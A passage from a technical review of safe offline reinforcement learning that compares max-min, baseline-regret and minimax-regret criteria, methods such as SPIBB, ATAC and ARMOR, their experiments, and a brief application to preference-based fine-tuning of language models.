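Laroche and colleagues explain the behavior by what the agent knows about the grid. In the center, the agent can infer that the reward will be 0. There are states near the goal with largely unknown transitions, so going there is risky.

But this explanation works only if heading for the goal can earn less than staying in the center. The true rewards are 0 and 1. If the method is given these rewards and only the transitions are uncertain, no policy can earn less than 0 in any model. Staying in the center earns exactly 0, so heading for the goal is never worse. The two tie if the adversary can always keep the agent from the goal. One step from the goal, the right move succeeds 75% of the time, and the adversary can reduce that chance to zero if the move has about 22 visits or fewer in the data. If every move along a complete route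 has more visits than that, heading for the goal has a positive worst case and max-min should prefer it.

If the rewards are uncertain too, staying put can be strictly better. Suppose each reward can be lower than its estimate by e(x, a), since the largest reward is 1. An action with 1,000 visits can then lower the return by 0.22 per step, or about 4.5 over an endless stay. A ten-step route through actions with 100 visits each can lower it by 0.71 per step, or about 5.7, and reaching the goal adds back only about 0.6. If only reward errors count, the agent does better by staying where it has the most data.

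The evidence conflicts on whether the set used in the experiment included reward errors. The definition in the paper by Laroche and colleagues includes reward errors of this size, but they say they used the solver of Petrik and colleagues, who assume known rewards. The released code also suggests that the rewards were known, since *soft_randomMDPs_main.py*, a script in the same repository for the follow-up experiments on Soft-SPIBB, passes the true rewards to the robust solver. If the grid experiment did the same, aversion to the unknown can't explain the result. The agent may have stayed in the center only because the solver had to break a tie between policies with a worst-case return of 0.

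Max-min fails in either case, but the two causes have different remedies. When policies tie on worst-case return, a designer could choose the one with the highest estimated return. Reward uncertainty would require better data or a narrower set.

### A penalty that worked at one setting

On the grid, reward adjustment with a penalty of κ/√N for N visits worked well only at κ = 0.003. At 0.002 or below it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 or above it stayed away from the goal, much as max-min did. Even at 0.003, some runs were catastrophic when the log was small, despite the high average.

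This window is suspiciously narrow. At κ = 0.004, an action with at least one visit is penalized by at most 0.004 per step, so even an endless run of such actions lowers the return by at most 0.08, while the baseline's return is 0.4. Every logged trajectory ends at the goal, so the agent can always reach it using only actions in the data. A penalty this small should not keep the agent from the goal.

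The code suggests another cause. To avoid dividing by zero, *soft_randomMDPs_main.py* starts every count at 0.00001. A trajectory ends when it reaches the final state, so the log has no actions there, and the penalty in that state is κ/√0.00001, or about 316κ. If the solver charges this penalty on arrival, reaching the goal is worth

1 − 0.95 × 316κ,

which is 0.40 at κ = 0.002, 0.10 at κ = 0.003 and −0.20 at κ = 0.004. The sign changes at about 0.0033, inside the gap between the setting that worked and the next one up. At κ = 0.003, the goal is worth only a tenth of its true reward, so the penalties on rare actions matter ten times as much. That is equivalent to a goal worth 1 and a κ of about 0.03. Scholl and colleagues later found that 0.05 worked best on random models with the same kind of reward.

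If the grid experiment used the same code, the method is less sensitive to its setting than it appeared. The catastrophic runs with small logs are a separate problem. On the random models, Laroche and colleagues found the method unsafe across a wide range of log sizes and baselines.

### Random data and baselines of different quality

Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment with logs from a uniformly random policy, but kept the same baseline as the standard to beat. Basic RL improved steadily with more data and became safe at 100 trajectories. Reward adjustment no longer had any advantage over it. The worst 1% of max-min runs still scored too low to appear on the graph, so max-min can't have failed only because the baseline rarely took some actions.

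SPIBB has no formal guarantee for random logs, but it still did significantly better than its competitors. It was not completely safe with 20 trajectories or fewer and a threshold of 10 or less. Its variant did slightly worse than SPIBB, because it benefits when the actions with the most data are better than average, which tends to be true when the log comes from a competent policy but not when the log is random.

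The next experiments used randomly generated models with 50 states and four actions, each leading to four possible next states. (The appendix gives 25 states, but the main text and the released script have 50.) The only reward is again 1 for reaching a final state, which Laroche and colleagues chose to be hard to reach. They graded the baselines from 0.1 to 0.9, on a scale where 0 matches a uniformly random policy and 1 matches the optimal one.

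The ranking of the methods depended on the quality of the baseline. With a baseline of grade 0.1, Basic RL and reward adjustment had the best averages and were the safest. SPIBB was too cautious with small logs because it kept copying the bad baseline, and it caught up only as the logs grew. With a baseline of grade 0.9, SPIBB's variant had the best average, followed by reward adjustment, SPIBB and Basic RL, though the averages were fairly close. In the worst 1% of runs, only SPIBB and its variant remained safe.

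These results use a scale on which 0 is the baseline's return and 1 is the optimal return, which magnifies losses when the baseline is good. Suppose a random policy earns 0.1 and the optimal one 0.6. A baseline of grade 0.9 earns 0.55, and a score of −0.5 means a return of 0.525. Laroche and colleagues note that such a policy is still good and that the tolerance ζ in SPIBB's guarantee allows for this loss.

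The way the researchers built the baselines may also have helped the methods that copy them. They started from the true optimal values of the actions, made the choices more random, and then added errors until the return fell to the target. A real clinic's rule would not contain information about those optimal values. In the follow-up experiments, the researchers therefore built each baseline first and then turned one ordinary state in the model into a second goal, which the baseline did not take into account.

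### Which results held up later

Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 repetitions on these altered random models, with a baseline of grade 0.9, and on a problem called Wet Chicken. In Wet Chicken, a boat on a five-by-five river earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall, but starts again far upstream if it goes over. The baseline steers for the middle of the river and paddles back once there, but takes a random action 10% of the time. Its return is 29.8, compared with 20.7 for random paddling and 43.1 for the optimal policy.

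On both problems, methods that lower the value of uncertain actions had the highest average returns, especially with large logs. Methods that restrict departures from the baseline generally did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with small logs. A variant of Soft-SPIBB that limits only increases in an action's probability did best among the restricting methods, and the original SPIBB methods did worst. Basic RL again did very badly in its worst runs, and several of the cautious methods also beat it on average.

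The advantage of staying close to a good baseline therefore appeared in both studies. The poor performance of max-min is less well established, because Scholl and colleagues left it out, relying on earlier findings by Laroche and colleagues and by Nadjahi and colleagues that it was not competitive. The finding by Nadjahi and colleagues may be flawed. In *soft_randomMDPs_main.py*, the robust solver receives state 24 as the final state, although the models have 50 states and their final states vary. Cell 24 is the last in a grid of 25 cells numbered from 0, so the number may be left over from the earlier grid experiment.

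One method in the comparison, R-MIN, is close to max-min with a much smaller uncertainty set. It assigns the lowest possible return to any action with three visits or fewer and treats every other estimate as exact. R-MIN was among the methods that did well on average but less well in the worst runs.

Neither later study included the baseline-regret algorithm, and the code released by Laroche and colleagues doesn't contain it. They left it out partly because it failed the acceptance test, which is a weak reason because max-min and reward adjustment also failed and they reported those two without the test. Their stronger reason is that the algorithm would have reduced to Basic RL, which they did run. Scholl and colleagues treat reward adjustment as an approximation to baseline regret, but without the acceptance test its formula has no term for the baseline. Neither study therefore tests the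 2016 finding that the approximate baseline-regret algorithm beats max-min with the acceptance test. That finding is still based on 40 runs of one problem and five of another.

### Tighter estimates of the error

In these comparisons, Scholl and colleagues chose each method's setting by its results on the benchmark, which someone with only a log cannot do. They then repeated the Wet Chicken experiment with settings chosen to give useful guarantees. The baseline now took 20% of its actions at random and earned 29.5.

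They left SPIBB out because it would have copied the baseline at any realistic log size. They calculated that guaranteeing a loss of at most 8 required a threshold of about 1.8 million visits for each state-action pair. (Their formula gives about 2.1 million at 95% confidence.) The table shows the remaining methods' average return in the worst 1% of runs. The first two columns of returns are for the provably safe version of Soft-SPIBB, first with Hoeffding's inequality and then with a bound that also uses the observed variance.

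| Logged steps | Soft-SPIBB, Hoeffding | Soft-SPIBB, variance-based | DUIPI | DUIPI's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With a million steps, the variance-based bound raised the gain over the baseline from 2.6 to 5.9, at the same guaranteed level of 21.5.

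Like max-min, DUIPI is pessimistic about return, but it estimates the variance of each action's value and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. Errors at different steps then combine as if they were independent, so 20 equal errors add up to √20 (about 4.5) times a single error instead of 20 times. With 500,000 steps, this put DUIPI's lower bound well above the baseline's return.

The result suggests that pessimism about return can work well when the error estimates are tight. But DUIPI's bound is less secure than the others, because it assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between them. The bound held in every run here, but in the earlier comparison, which used a setting chosen for performance, DUIPI had serious trouble estimating the variance on the same problem.

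Better mathematics has reduced the amount of data SPIBB requires, but not by enough. Engelen and colleagues give a threshold in which the number of states no longer appears as an exponent. For Wet Chicken with the same tolerance, this lowers the threshold from 2.1 million visits per state-action pair to about 1.2 million. They cite the habit of setting thresholds by hand, instead of using the theoretical values, as a sign of how much data existing methods need. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the threshold as one that users typically choose themselves, and presents SPIBB as a practical alternative to optimizing over a whole set of models.

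## The same contrast with neural networks and large state spaces

In 2022, Cheng and colleagues compared untested max-min with a baseline-regret method on simulated robots, which none of the studies on small problems did. They ran two versions of one program that differ in a single term. One version uses a pessimistic estimate of a policy's return, and the other uses a pessimistic estimate of its improvement over the behavior policy.

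A robot's state consists of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so a log almost never contains the same state twice. Nearly every count N(x, a) is 0 or 1, and an uncertainty set built from counts excludes nothing. The methods in this section instead use what happened in one state to inform estimates for similar states, usually with a neural network.

### Value functions that fit the log

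Many of these methods work with values and never estimate transition probabilities. Let Q^π(x, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state x and following policy π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q^π(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ E[ Q^π(x′, π) ],

where Q^π(x′, π) is the average value of the actions that π takes in the next state x′. Only the true Q^π satisfies the equation at every state and action. A log can check it only where there are data, so many other functions may fit the log equally well.

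Random transitions complicate the check. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0. Ignoring reward and discounting, the action's correct value is 5, but every sample is 5 too high or 5 too low, so the squared error is 25. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) therefore subtracts the smallest squared error that any available function could achieve on the same samples. Here that is also about 25, so the correct function's remaining error is about 0.

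Let F be the set of functions that the network can represent, and let F_π contain those whose remaining error for policy π is at most a threshold ε. The algorithm solves

max_π min_{f∈F_π} f(x₀, π),

where x₀ is the starting state. This is the worst-case return objective with value functions in place of models. One difference is that every policy has its own set F_π, whereas Ξ was the same for all policies.

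The threshold must be large enough to keep the true Q^π in the set. If F contains the true values, Xie and colleagues use a threshold of 139 V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ) / n, where V_max is again the largest possible return, Π is the set of policies and n is the number of logged transitions. With a million functions, a million policies and δ = 0.05, the threshold is about 4,300 V_max² / n. No function's error can exceed V_max², so the set excludes no functions until the log has about 4,300 transitions.

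The algorithm is less pessimistic than methods, such as the reward-adjusted method, that subtract a penalty at every state and action. It minimizes only the value at the start, and the minimizing function must still fit the Bellman equation on the data. For problems with linear structure and few actions, its guarantee needs less data than an earlier penalty method's, by a factor of up to the number of features.

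But the algorithm can still do worse than the behavior policy, for the same reason as max-min over models. Its shortfall against any policy is at most the gap between the highest and lowest starting values in that policy's set. Xie and colleagues split this shortfall into two parts. One part comes from states and actions that the log covers, and it shrinks as 1/√n. The other comes from those the log doesn't cover, and it disappears if all the functions in the set agree there. For the behavior policy, only the first part remains.

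Searching all policies this way is impractical, so Xie and colleagues also propose a step-by-step version called PSPI. As Jiang and Xie explain, it starts from a random policy and finds a pessimistic value function for it. It then multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, and repeats both steps with the new policy. The final policy follows one of the intermediate policies, chosen at random for each run.

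### A critic that compares the learner with the log

Cheng and colleagues' method, Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), trains two kinds of network against each other. The *actor* is the new policy π, and the *critic* is a value function f that evaluates it. The method uses two quantities:

L(π, f) = E_B[ f(x, π) − f(x, a) ]

B(π, f) = E_B[ ( f(x, a) − r(x, a) − γ E[f(x′, π)] )² ]

E_B is the average over the states and actions that the behavior policy visits. L measures how much better the actor's actions are than the logged ones, according to f. B measures how far f departs from the Bellman equation.

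For each policy π, the critic f^π minimizes L(π, f) + βB(π, f), and the actor maximizes L(π, f^π). The critic therefore favors values that fit the data but make the actor look worse than the behavior policy. The weight β ≥ 0 sets the penalty for fitting the data poorly, so the critic can be very pessimistic when β is small.

The proof of safety is short. Write ρ(π) for the true return. A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, adds up the effects of replacing the behavior policy's actions with the actor's:

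(1 − γ)[ ρ(π) − ρ(π_B) ] = L(π, Q^π).

Since Q^π satisfies the Bellman equation, B(π, Q^π) = 0, and adding β times this term changes nothing. The critic minimizes the sum of the two terms, so

L(π, Q^π) + βB(π, Q^π) ≥ L(π, f^π) + βB(π, f^π) ≥ L(π, f^π).

The actor's objective is therefore at most 1 − γ times the true improvement, for any β. If the actor copies the behavior policy, the two terms of L cancel for every f, so the objective is exactly zero. The actor maximizes this objective, so its true improvement is at least zero. As in the proof for finite models, the argument works because the baseline is compared with itself.

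At β = 0, the critic's objective doesn't depend on rewards or transitions. The critic can choose any function in F that scores the actor's actions below the logged ones, so the actor can be sure of matching the behavior policy's score only by imitating it. ATAC then becomes a form of imitation learning. With a larger β, the data rule out some of these functions, which makes improvement over the behavior policy possible.

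### One decision at several settings of β

A one-step example shows how the two kinds of pessimism respond to β. Suppose doctors give treatment A to 90% of patients and treatment B to 10%. Scores lie between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the behavior policy's return is 0.48. Assume the log has enough data to determine these means exactly.

In the absolute version, the critic minimizes f(π) + βB(π, f) and the actor maximizes f(π), the average value that f assigns to the policy's treatments. In both versions, f must stay between 0 and 1.

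| β | Share given B, relative | Return, relative | Share given B, absolute | Return, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.480 | Any, since all policies tie | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 0.482 | 77.5% | 0.345 |
| 1 | 8.2% | 0.484 | 55% | 0.390 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.487 | 6.4% | 0.487 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.498 | 1% | 0.498 |

At β = 1, the absolute version gives more than half the patients the worse treatment, although the log contains no errors. Its critic lowers each treatment's value by the fraction of patients who get it under the policy, divided by 2β times the fraction who get it in the log. The value of B is already 0 and cannot fall further. For the behavior policy the two fractions are equal, so the value of A falls by 0.5, to 0, and the policy's pessimistic return is 0. A policy that gives A to 45% of patients lowers the value of A by 0.25, which leaves 0.25. Its pessimistic return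 is 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.11, so the absolute version selects it over the behavior policy.

The relative critic lowers the value of a treatment only if the actor uses it more than the doctors do, and raises it if the actor uses it less. In this example, the actor's share of each treatment is the doctors' share times 1 + β(score − 0.48), as long as this product is not negative. More weight on the data moves patients gradually from B to A. When β is 2 or more, the floor of 0 no longer affects the absolute version's choice, and the two versions agree.

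With a finite log, a large β carries a risk of its own, because it commits the critic to chance results in the data. Cheng and colleagues show that, with high probability, ATAC's loss to the behavior policy is at most a constant times

[ V_max / (1 − γ) ] · √(d / n) + βV_max² d / [ (1 − γ)n ],

plus an error for imperfect optimization. Here d measures the size of the function and policy classes. The strict guarantee has become one with a tolerance, but for any fixed β the two statistical terms shrink to zero as the log grows. β can even grow with the log, provided it grows more slowly than n.

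The setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend for competing with other well-covered policies grows as n^(2/3), so it is within this range. The resulting bound shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. A constrained version of the method would need only four times as much, but it is harder to implement.

### What happened when researchers varied β

Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated robots that walk or run and simulated hands that manipulate objects. The networks were small, with three hidden layers of 256 units. Each run consisted of 100 rounds of imitation followed by 900 rounds of ATAC. They tried β = 0 and nine values from 0.004 to 256, with 10 random seeds for each.

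On one log from a one-legged hopping robot, ATAC beat the behavior policy for β from 0.01 to 10, while the absolute version beat it only in a narrow range of β. These results overstate the performance of both versions because they use the best of nine policies saved during each run, chosen by testing them in the simulator.

Comparing the final policies is stricter. The table shows their median scores for some of the logs, with the best β for each version. A random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

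| Log | Behavior policy | Relative (ATAC) | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.2 | 85.6 | 94.8 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 64.7 | 111.9 | 46.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium skill | 40.6 | 53.3 | 36.8 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.3 | 94.8 | 39.7 |
| Hand opening a door, expert | 100.5 | 99.3 | 48.3 |

ATAC's final policy beat the behavior policy on all 12 logs of walking and running robots, while the absolute version's final policy beat it on nine. On the other three, the absolute version's best setting was β = 0, where the critic does not use the rewards. Each run started with imitation, so the policy probably did best when later training changed it least. These failures are the clearest experimental evidence that maximizing a pessimistic return can lose to the behavior policy even after tuning. But the absolute version was competitive on most of the other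 logs, and it did better than ATAC on the medium-skill hopper log.

ATAC was less reliable during training. Cheng and colleagues scored policies from round 100 to round 900 across all seeds and settings of β. On two logs that mix data from different stages of an earlier training run, at least 30% of these policies returned at least 90% less than the behavior policy. The sample includes unfinished policies and very large values of β, which the theory does not cover.

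ATAC also failed on logs that included human demonstrations. On one log of a hand turning a pen, the demonstrations scored 207.8 and ATAC's final policy scored 53.1. No other method in the comparison matched the demonstrators either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on more than the current state. If so, no policy in Π could copy them, and the proof would not apply, because it requires the behavior policy to be in Π.

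The theory suggests that an operator who can run a few trials can tune β by starting at 0 and raising it until performance drops. If the assumptions hold, none of the policies tried should be much worse than the behavior policy. The absolute version has no such safe starting point, since every policy has the same objective value at β = 0.

### A second comparison, with missing rewards

*MAHALO* (Li, Boots and Cheng, 2023) extends ATAC to logs in which some transitions have no recorded reward and others no recorded action. The method also learns a reward function, which can be pessimistic wherever the data don't determine the reward. It keeps ATAC's guarantee, with an additional error term for the rewards.

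Li and colleagues also built an absolute version and report that it was more sensitive to its settings. This agrees with the earlier comparison but adds little evidence, because they give no results across settings. They do report scores after tuning, in five scenarios for each of three robots. The absolute version scored higher in eight of the ten cases with the hopper and the walker, often by only a few points. It scored lower in all five cases with the half-cheetah, including one where it scored 28.6 against 68.3. They attribute the lower half-cheetah scores to PSPI, on which they based the absolute version and which had also done poorly with that robot in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

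The absolute version has one advantage in the bounds on the shortfall from other policies. Its error from missing rewards depends only on the states and actions of the comparison policy. The relative version's error also depends on those of the behavior policy, because estimating an improvement requires estimates for both policies.

### A baseline that did not produce the log

ATAC can only use the behavior policy as its baseline, because L compares the actor's actions with the logged ones. A hospital might want a policy that does at least as well as its own treatment rule but have data only from another hospital. Bhardwaj and colleagues' ARMOR handles this case by learning a model of the environment, in which it can run any baseline.

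In theory, ARMOR solves the baseline-regret problem over every model that fits the log nearly as well as the best one. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the transitions plus a squared error for the rewards, and a model is included if its loss is within α of the lowest. If the rewards are known, α = 3 keeps every model under which the logged transitions are at least a twentieth as probable as under the best model.

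The safety proof for finite models carries over for any α above a constant times log(|M|/δ), if the class of |M| models contains the true one. This threshold doesn't depend on the size of the logged dataset, whereas the safe range for ATAC's β does.

In the example of five positions in a row, the log lacks experience of going right, and simulated runs in the adversary's model supply it. The program runs both the actor and the baseline in the adversary's model, starting from logged states, and trains the actor and critic on the results. It replaces the limit α with penalties for violating the Bellman equation and for fitting the log badly. If the penalty for fitting the log badly is zero, the actor learns to imitate the baseline in simulated states.

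Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 14 D4RL logs of medium or mixed quality. The baseline was a policy trained to imitate an expert, and it often took actions that the log did not contain. ARMOR was no worse than the baseline on all 14 logs and strictly better on five. On 12 logs, the baseline was strictly better than the policy ARMOR learned from the log alone, so replacing the near-expert baseline with that policy would have lowered the return.

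"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the test could miss a loss smaller than the noise. The actor's design may also have helped, because it adds a learned correction to the baseline's action, and a small correction keeps the policy close to the baseline whatever the objective. "Strictly better" required the intervals not to overlap, and a near-expert baseline often left little room for improvement.

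### Where the guarantees stop

The safety proofs assume that the adversary finds the exact worst case, but a neural network trained by gradient steps may stop short of it. Suppose ATAC's critic ends with a loss κ above the minimum. The proof still works with κ subtracted from the lower bound, so the policy's return may fall below the behavior policy's by up to κ/(1 − γ). Cheng and colleagues used γ = 0.99, which multiplies the critic's error by 100. They therefore gave the critic a learning rate 1,000 times the actor's, so that it could get close to its minimum loss after each change in the policy. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that a weak adversary also breaks ARMOR's guarantee.

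Even a perfect adversary can search only the functions or models that its network can represent. If these don't include the true values or model, the computed worst case may be higher than the true return. A larger network reduces this risk, but it makes the search harder and the bounds require more data. The actor, for its part, may be unable to copy human demonstrators.

The programs also differ from the algorithms in the proofs. ATAC's theoretical version returns a random mixture of all the policies from training, but the experiments used the last policy or the best saved one. Jiang and Xie write in their 2025 review that practical programs also update values backward, fixing the estimates for later steps before fitting earlier ones. Pessimism about the starting state then has little influence on the later estimates, although the theory requires it to affect all the estimates together.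 Jiang and Xie list efficient optimization over a separate class of policies, such as one neural network for the actor, as an open problem.

One-step decisions avoid much of this difficulty because they have no later values to estimate. The baseline-relative methods described earlier for job training (2025) and for policies that may abstain (2026) use explicit bounds or statistical tests and need no adversarial network.

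### Learning from preferences

Developers often fine-tune language models on human comparisons between responses. They commonly penalize the new model for departing from a reference model by the average logarithm of how much more probable its responses have become. Jiang and Xie consider this a very weak restraint. The logarithm is only 6.9 for a response that becomes a thousand times as probable, and 13.8 for one that becomes a million times as probable. They cite work on language models in which such penalties alone failed to keep policies within the range of the data. The penalty also measures only how far the new model has moved, not whether it is better than the reference model under every reward function that fits the comparisons.

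A baseline-regret objective would check this, and it also suits comparison data. In the usual statistical model, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response changes none of these chances, so the data cannot determine which reward counts as zero. Unlike baseline regret, a worst-case return depends on where the designer sets that zero.

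Suppose the comparisons leave two possible reward functions for three responses to a prompt. A light revision beats the baseline's response by 1 under both. A complete rewrite beats it by 3 under one and is worse by 1 under the other. If the designer gives the baseline's response a reward of 0 under both, the worst cases are 1 for the revision and −1 for the rewrite, so max-min picks the revision. If the designer instead gives the rewrite a reward of 0 under both, the worst cases are −2 for the revision and 0 for the rewrite, so max-min picks the rewrite, which may be worse than the baseline's response.

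The baseline-regret objective picks the revision in both cases, because any constant added to all rewards cancels in the subtraction. Setting the baseline's average reward to zero under every reward function makes the two objectives identical.

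## Which criterion fits the goal of never doing worse than current practice

Take again the rival policy that returns 11 if an uncertain outcome is good and −9 if it is bad, and the baseline that returns 10 or −10. Now add an option that returns 0 either way. Maximizing the worst-case return picks the new option, while maximizing the worst-case improvement over the baseline picks the rival. A third criterion, *minimax regret*, compares each policy with the best policy for each model and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. Here it also picks the rival, whose largest shortfall is 9, compared with 10 for the baseline and 11 for the new option. Russel lists regret-based methods as a separate family.

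### Three criteria, three choices

The worst-case returns are −9 for the rival, −10 for the baseline and 0 for the constant option, so max-min picks the constant option. Randomizing doesn't help, because giving the rival a share p of the decisions lowers the worst case to −9p. If the outcome is good, the constant option returns 10 less than the baseline.

Minimax regret measures each policy against the best one for each outcome, which is the rival if the outcome is good (a return of 11) and the constant option if it is bad (a return of 0). The regrets in the good and bad outcomes are 0 and 9 for the rival, 1 and 10 for the baseline, and 11 and 0 for the constant option. Without randomizing, minimax regret selects the rival, whose largest regret is 9. Mixing the rival with the constant option lowers the largest regret. If the rival is chosen with probability p and the constant option otherwise,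 the regret is 11(1 − p) if the outcome is good and 9p if it is bad. Both equal 4.95 at p = 0.55. This mixture returns 0.55 × 11 = 6.05 if the outcome is good, which is 3.95 less than the baseline.

The rival improves on the baseline by 1 in both models, while the constant option changes the return by −10 in the good model and +10 in the other. A mixture that gives the rival a share p improves on the baseline by 11p − 10 in the good model. This is below 1 unless p is 1, so the baseline regret criterion picks the rival alone.

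| Criterion | Choice | Return if good | Return if bad | Largest regret | Worst-case improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | Constant option | 0 | 0 | 11 | −10 |
| Minimax regret | 55% rival, 45% constant | 6.05 | −4.95 | 4.95 | −3.95 |
| Baseline regret | Rival | 11 | −9 | 9 | 1 |

Only the last choice never does worse than the baseline.

### When each criterion is the right one

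Baseline regret fits the goal of never doing worse than current practice because it maximizes the smallest improvement over current practice. But pursuing this goal can lower the average return. If the good outcome has probability q, the rival returns 20q − 9 on average, so the constant option is better whenever q is below 45%. At q = 10%, the rival averages −7, but the baseline-regret objective still selects it because the uncertainty set contains no probabilities and the constant option might return 10 less than current practice.

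Worst-case return is the right criterion when the requirement is an absolute floor. A company that goes bankrupt if it loses more than 5 should take the constant option. The rival could lose 9, which would bankrupt the company even though its current policy would have lost 10. A guarantee of doing no worse than the current policy is therefore the wrong requirement for this company.

Minimax regret suits someone who expects others to judge the decision in hindsight, against the best that anyone could have done. It also needs no baseline, which helps when there is no current practice. Its drawback is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose we add a gamble that returns 20 in the good model and −30 in the bad one. The best return in the good model is now 20, so the rival's regret is 9 in both models, while the 55–45 mixture's largest regret rises to 13.95. Minimax regret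 now selects the rival alone. Adding the gamble can't change the choice between the other options under the other two criteria, because neither scores a policy against the other candidates.

### Different goals or better and worse methods

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that neither return maximization nor regret minimization can be called better, because they define the learner's goal differently. Each is by definition optimal for its own guarantee. The distinction doesn't matter when a program can experiment, because its experiments eventually resolve any uncertainty that affects the decision, and in a single known model, regret is a constant minus the return. A fixed log may never resolve that uncertainty. The constant then differs between models, so the model with the worst return need not be the one with the worst regret.

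Jiang and Xie repeat the argument in their review and call the objectives design choices that reflect our preferences. Both also worked on the earlier paper, so the review isn't independent support. But the argument needs little support because it follows from the definitions, and the three choices above illustrate it. The choice of criterion still isn't arbitrary, because only one of the three fits a hospital's goal of doing no worse than it does now. Methods meant to serve the same criterion can also still be compared, since one of them may use a needlessly wide set or search it badly.

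Bhardwaj and colleagues use the argument to reply to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, a 2021 paper by Xiao, Wu and colleagues. That paper shows that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic algorithms have equally good worst-case guarantees on regret in bandit problems with logged data. Bhardwaj and colleagues respond that this doesn't show pessimism is pointless, because the algorithms are optimistic or pessimistic about return, while the theorem compares their regret.

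The clinic's two treatments show why the distinction matters. The current treatment returns between 2 and 10, and the alternative has a known return of a. A chooser who is pessimistic about return switches whenever a is above 2. At a = 3 this risks a regret of 7. An optimist stays whenever a is below 10, and at a = 9 this also risks a regret of 7. Over all values of a, each can have a regret of almost 8, so pessimism about return has no advantage here. Being cautious about regret means something else, namely comparing the possible regret from switching, 10 − a, with that from staying, a − 2. Without randomizing, the clinic should then switch only if a is above 6, the midpoint of the interval. That is the neutral rule, and its regret never exceeds 4. (Theorems of this kind usually ignore constant factors, so the difference between 4 and 8 doesn't contradict the result.)

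The two papers seem to disagree about whether regret minimization is a special case of the baseline-regret objective. Bhardwaj and colleagues say that it is, as is return maximization, depending on the baseline. Jiang and Xie say that minimax regret is not, because its comparator changes with the model, while a baseline is one fixed policy. Both are correct in a sense. If the designer sets the baseline to the minimax-regret policy, the objective returns that policy, but the designer must first find it by another method.

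### Baselines that no policy can certifiably beat

The reason it returns the same policy is a general result about *fixed points*, the baselines for which the highest worst-case improvement is zero. Max-min policies are one example, and Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the rest. A policy is a fixed point exactly when it solves

max_π min_{ξ∈Ξ′} [ ρ(π, ξ) + ψ(ξ) ]

for some subset Ξ′ of the uncertainty set and some function ψ that assigns a number to each model. In one direction, the argument for max-min still works, because adding ψ(ξ) to both policies' returns doesn't change which is higher in any model. In the other direction, any fixed point solves the formula with Ξ′ = Ξ and ψ(ξ) equal to minus its own return in ξ.

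With ψ = 0 and the whole set, the formula gives max-min. With ψ(ξ) equal to minus the best possible return in ξ, it gives minimax regret. If Ξ′ contains a single model, which can be any model in Ξ, even the most optimistic, the formula gives the best policy for that model. If a clinic planned for the best case its data allow, no method could certify an improvement on the resulting policy. So when a method finds no certified improvement, that is evidence about the data, but only very weak evidence about whether the baseline is good.

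Maximizing worst-case improvement can also keep a clinic on a worse option that it already chose under max-min. Suppose the clinic adopted the constant option as its current practice, and the outcome is in fact good. Compared with this new baseline, the old one is better by 10 in the good model and worse by 10 in the bad model, while the rival is better by 11 and worse by 9. Any mixture of the two also loses in the bad model, so the highest worst-case improvement is zero. Although the criterion would have prevented the original switch, the clinic now stays with the constant option and earns 0 instead of the 10 it used to earn.

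New data that rule out the bad model would let the clinic leave the constant option. But the constant option never reaches the uncertain state, so the clinic's own records will never contain such data. The rival does reach that state, so if the outcome there is bad, the clinic will find out after some early losses and can then switch to the constant option, with a guaranteed improvement of 9. None of the three criteria takes this into account, because each treats the decision as final.

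### Confidence and tolerance over many updates

Even an exact baseline-regret method guarantees its result only with probability 1 − δ. Many organizations would accept δ = 0.05 for a single update. But if a company updates its policy 20 times, each time with independent data and a 5% failure probability, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This is an upper limit, since the true failure probability may be far below δ. Even when the guarantee fails because the uncertainty set misses the true model, the new policy may still be an improvement.

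To keep the total risk at 5%, the company can use δ = 0.0025 for each update. With the L1 set for the clinic's 25 conditions and four treatments, this widens every margin by only about 6%, because the formula depends much more on the number of states than on δ. In a single test of the difference between two policies, the same change raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.64 to 2.81, so the test needs about three times as much data.

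Tolerances are harder to control. Laroche and colleagues show that the best policy in the estimated model loses at most ζ to the baseline, with high probability, if every state-action pair has

N(x, a) ≥ [ 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) ] · log( 2|X| |A| 2^|X| / δ )

visits. For the clinic, with γ = 0.95 and a tolerance of a tenth of V_max, this comes to about 8.2 million visits per pair. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 adds about 12%. Reducing ζ by a factor of 20 multiplies the requirement by 400. And the company may need that reduction, because if each new policy becomes the baseline for the next update, 20 updates could together lose 20ζ.

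A company could instead keep the original policy as its baseline. Every later policy would then be within ζ of the original, but an update could lose everything earlier updates had gained. The log is also a problem, because after the first update more and more of its data comes from newer policies. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a guarantee *weak* if the baseline has to be the policy that collected the data, and *strong* if it can be any policy the method can represent. A company needs a strong guarantee if it keeps its original baseline, or if it wants to match its latest policy using mostly older records.

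### What "no worse" leaves out

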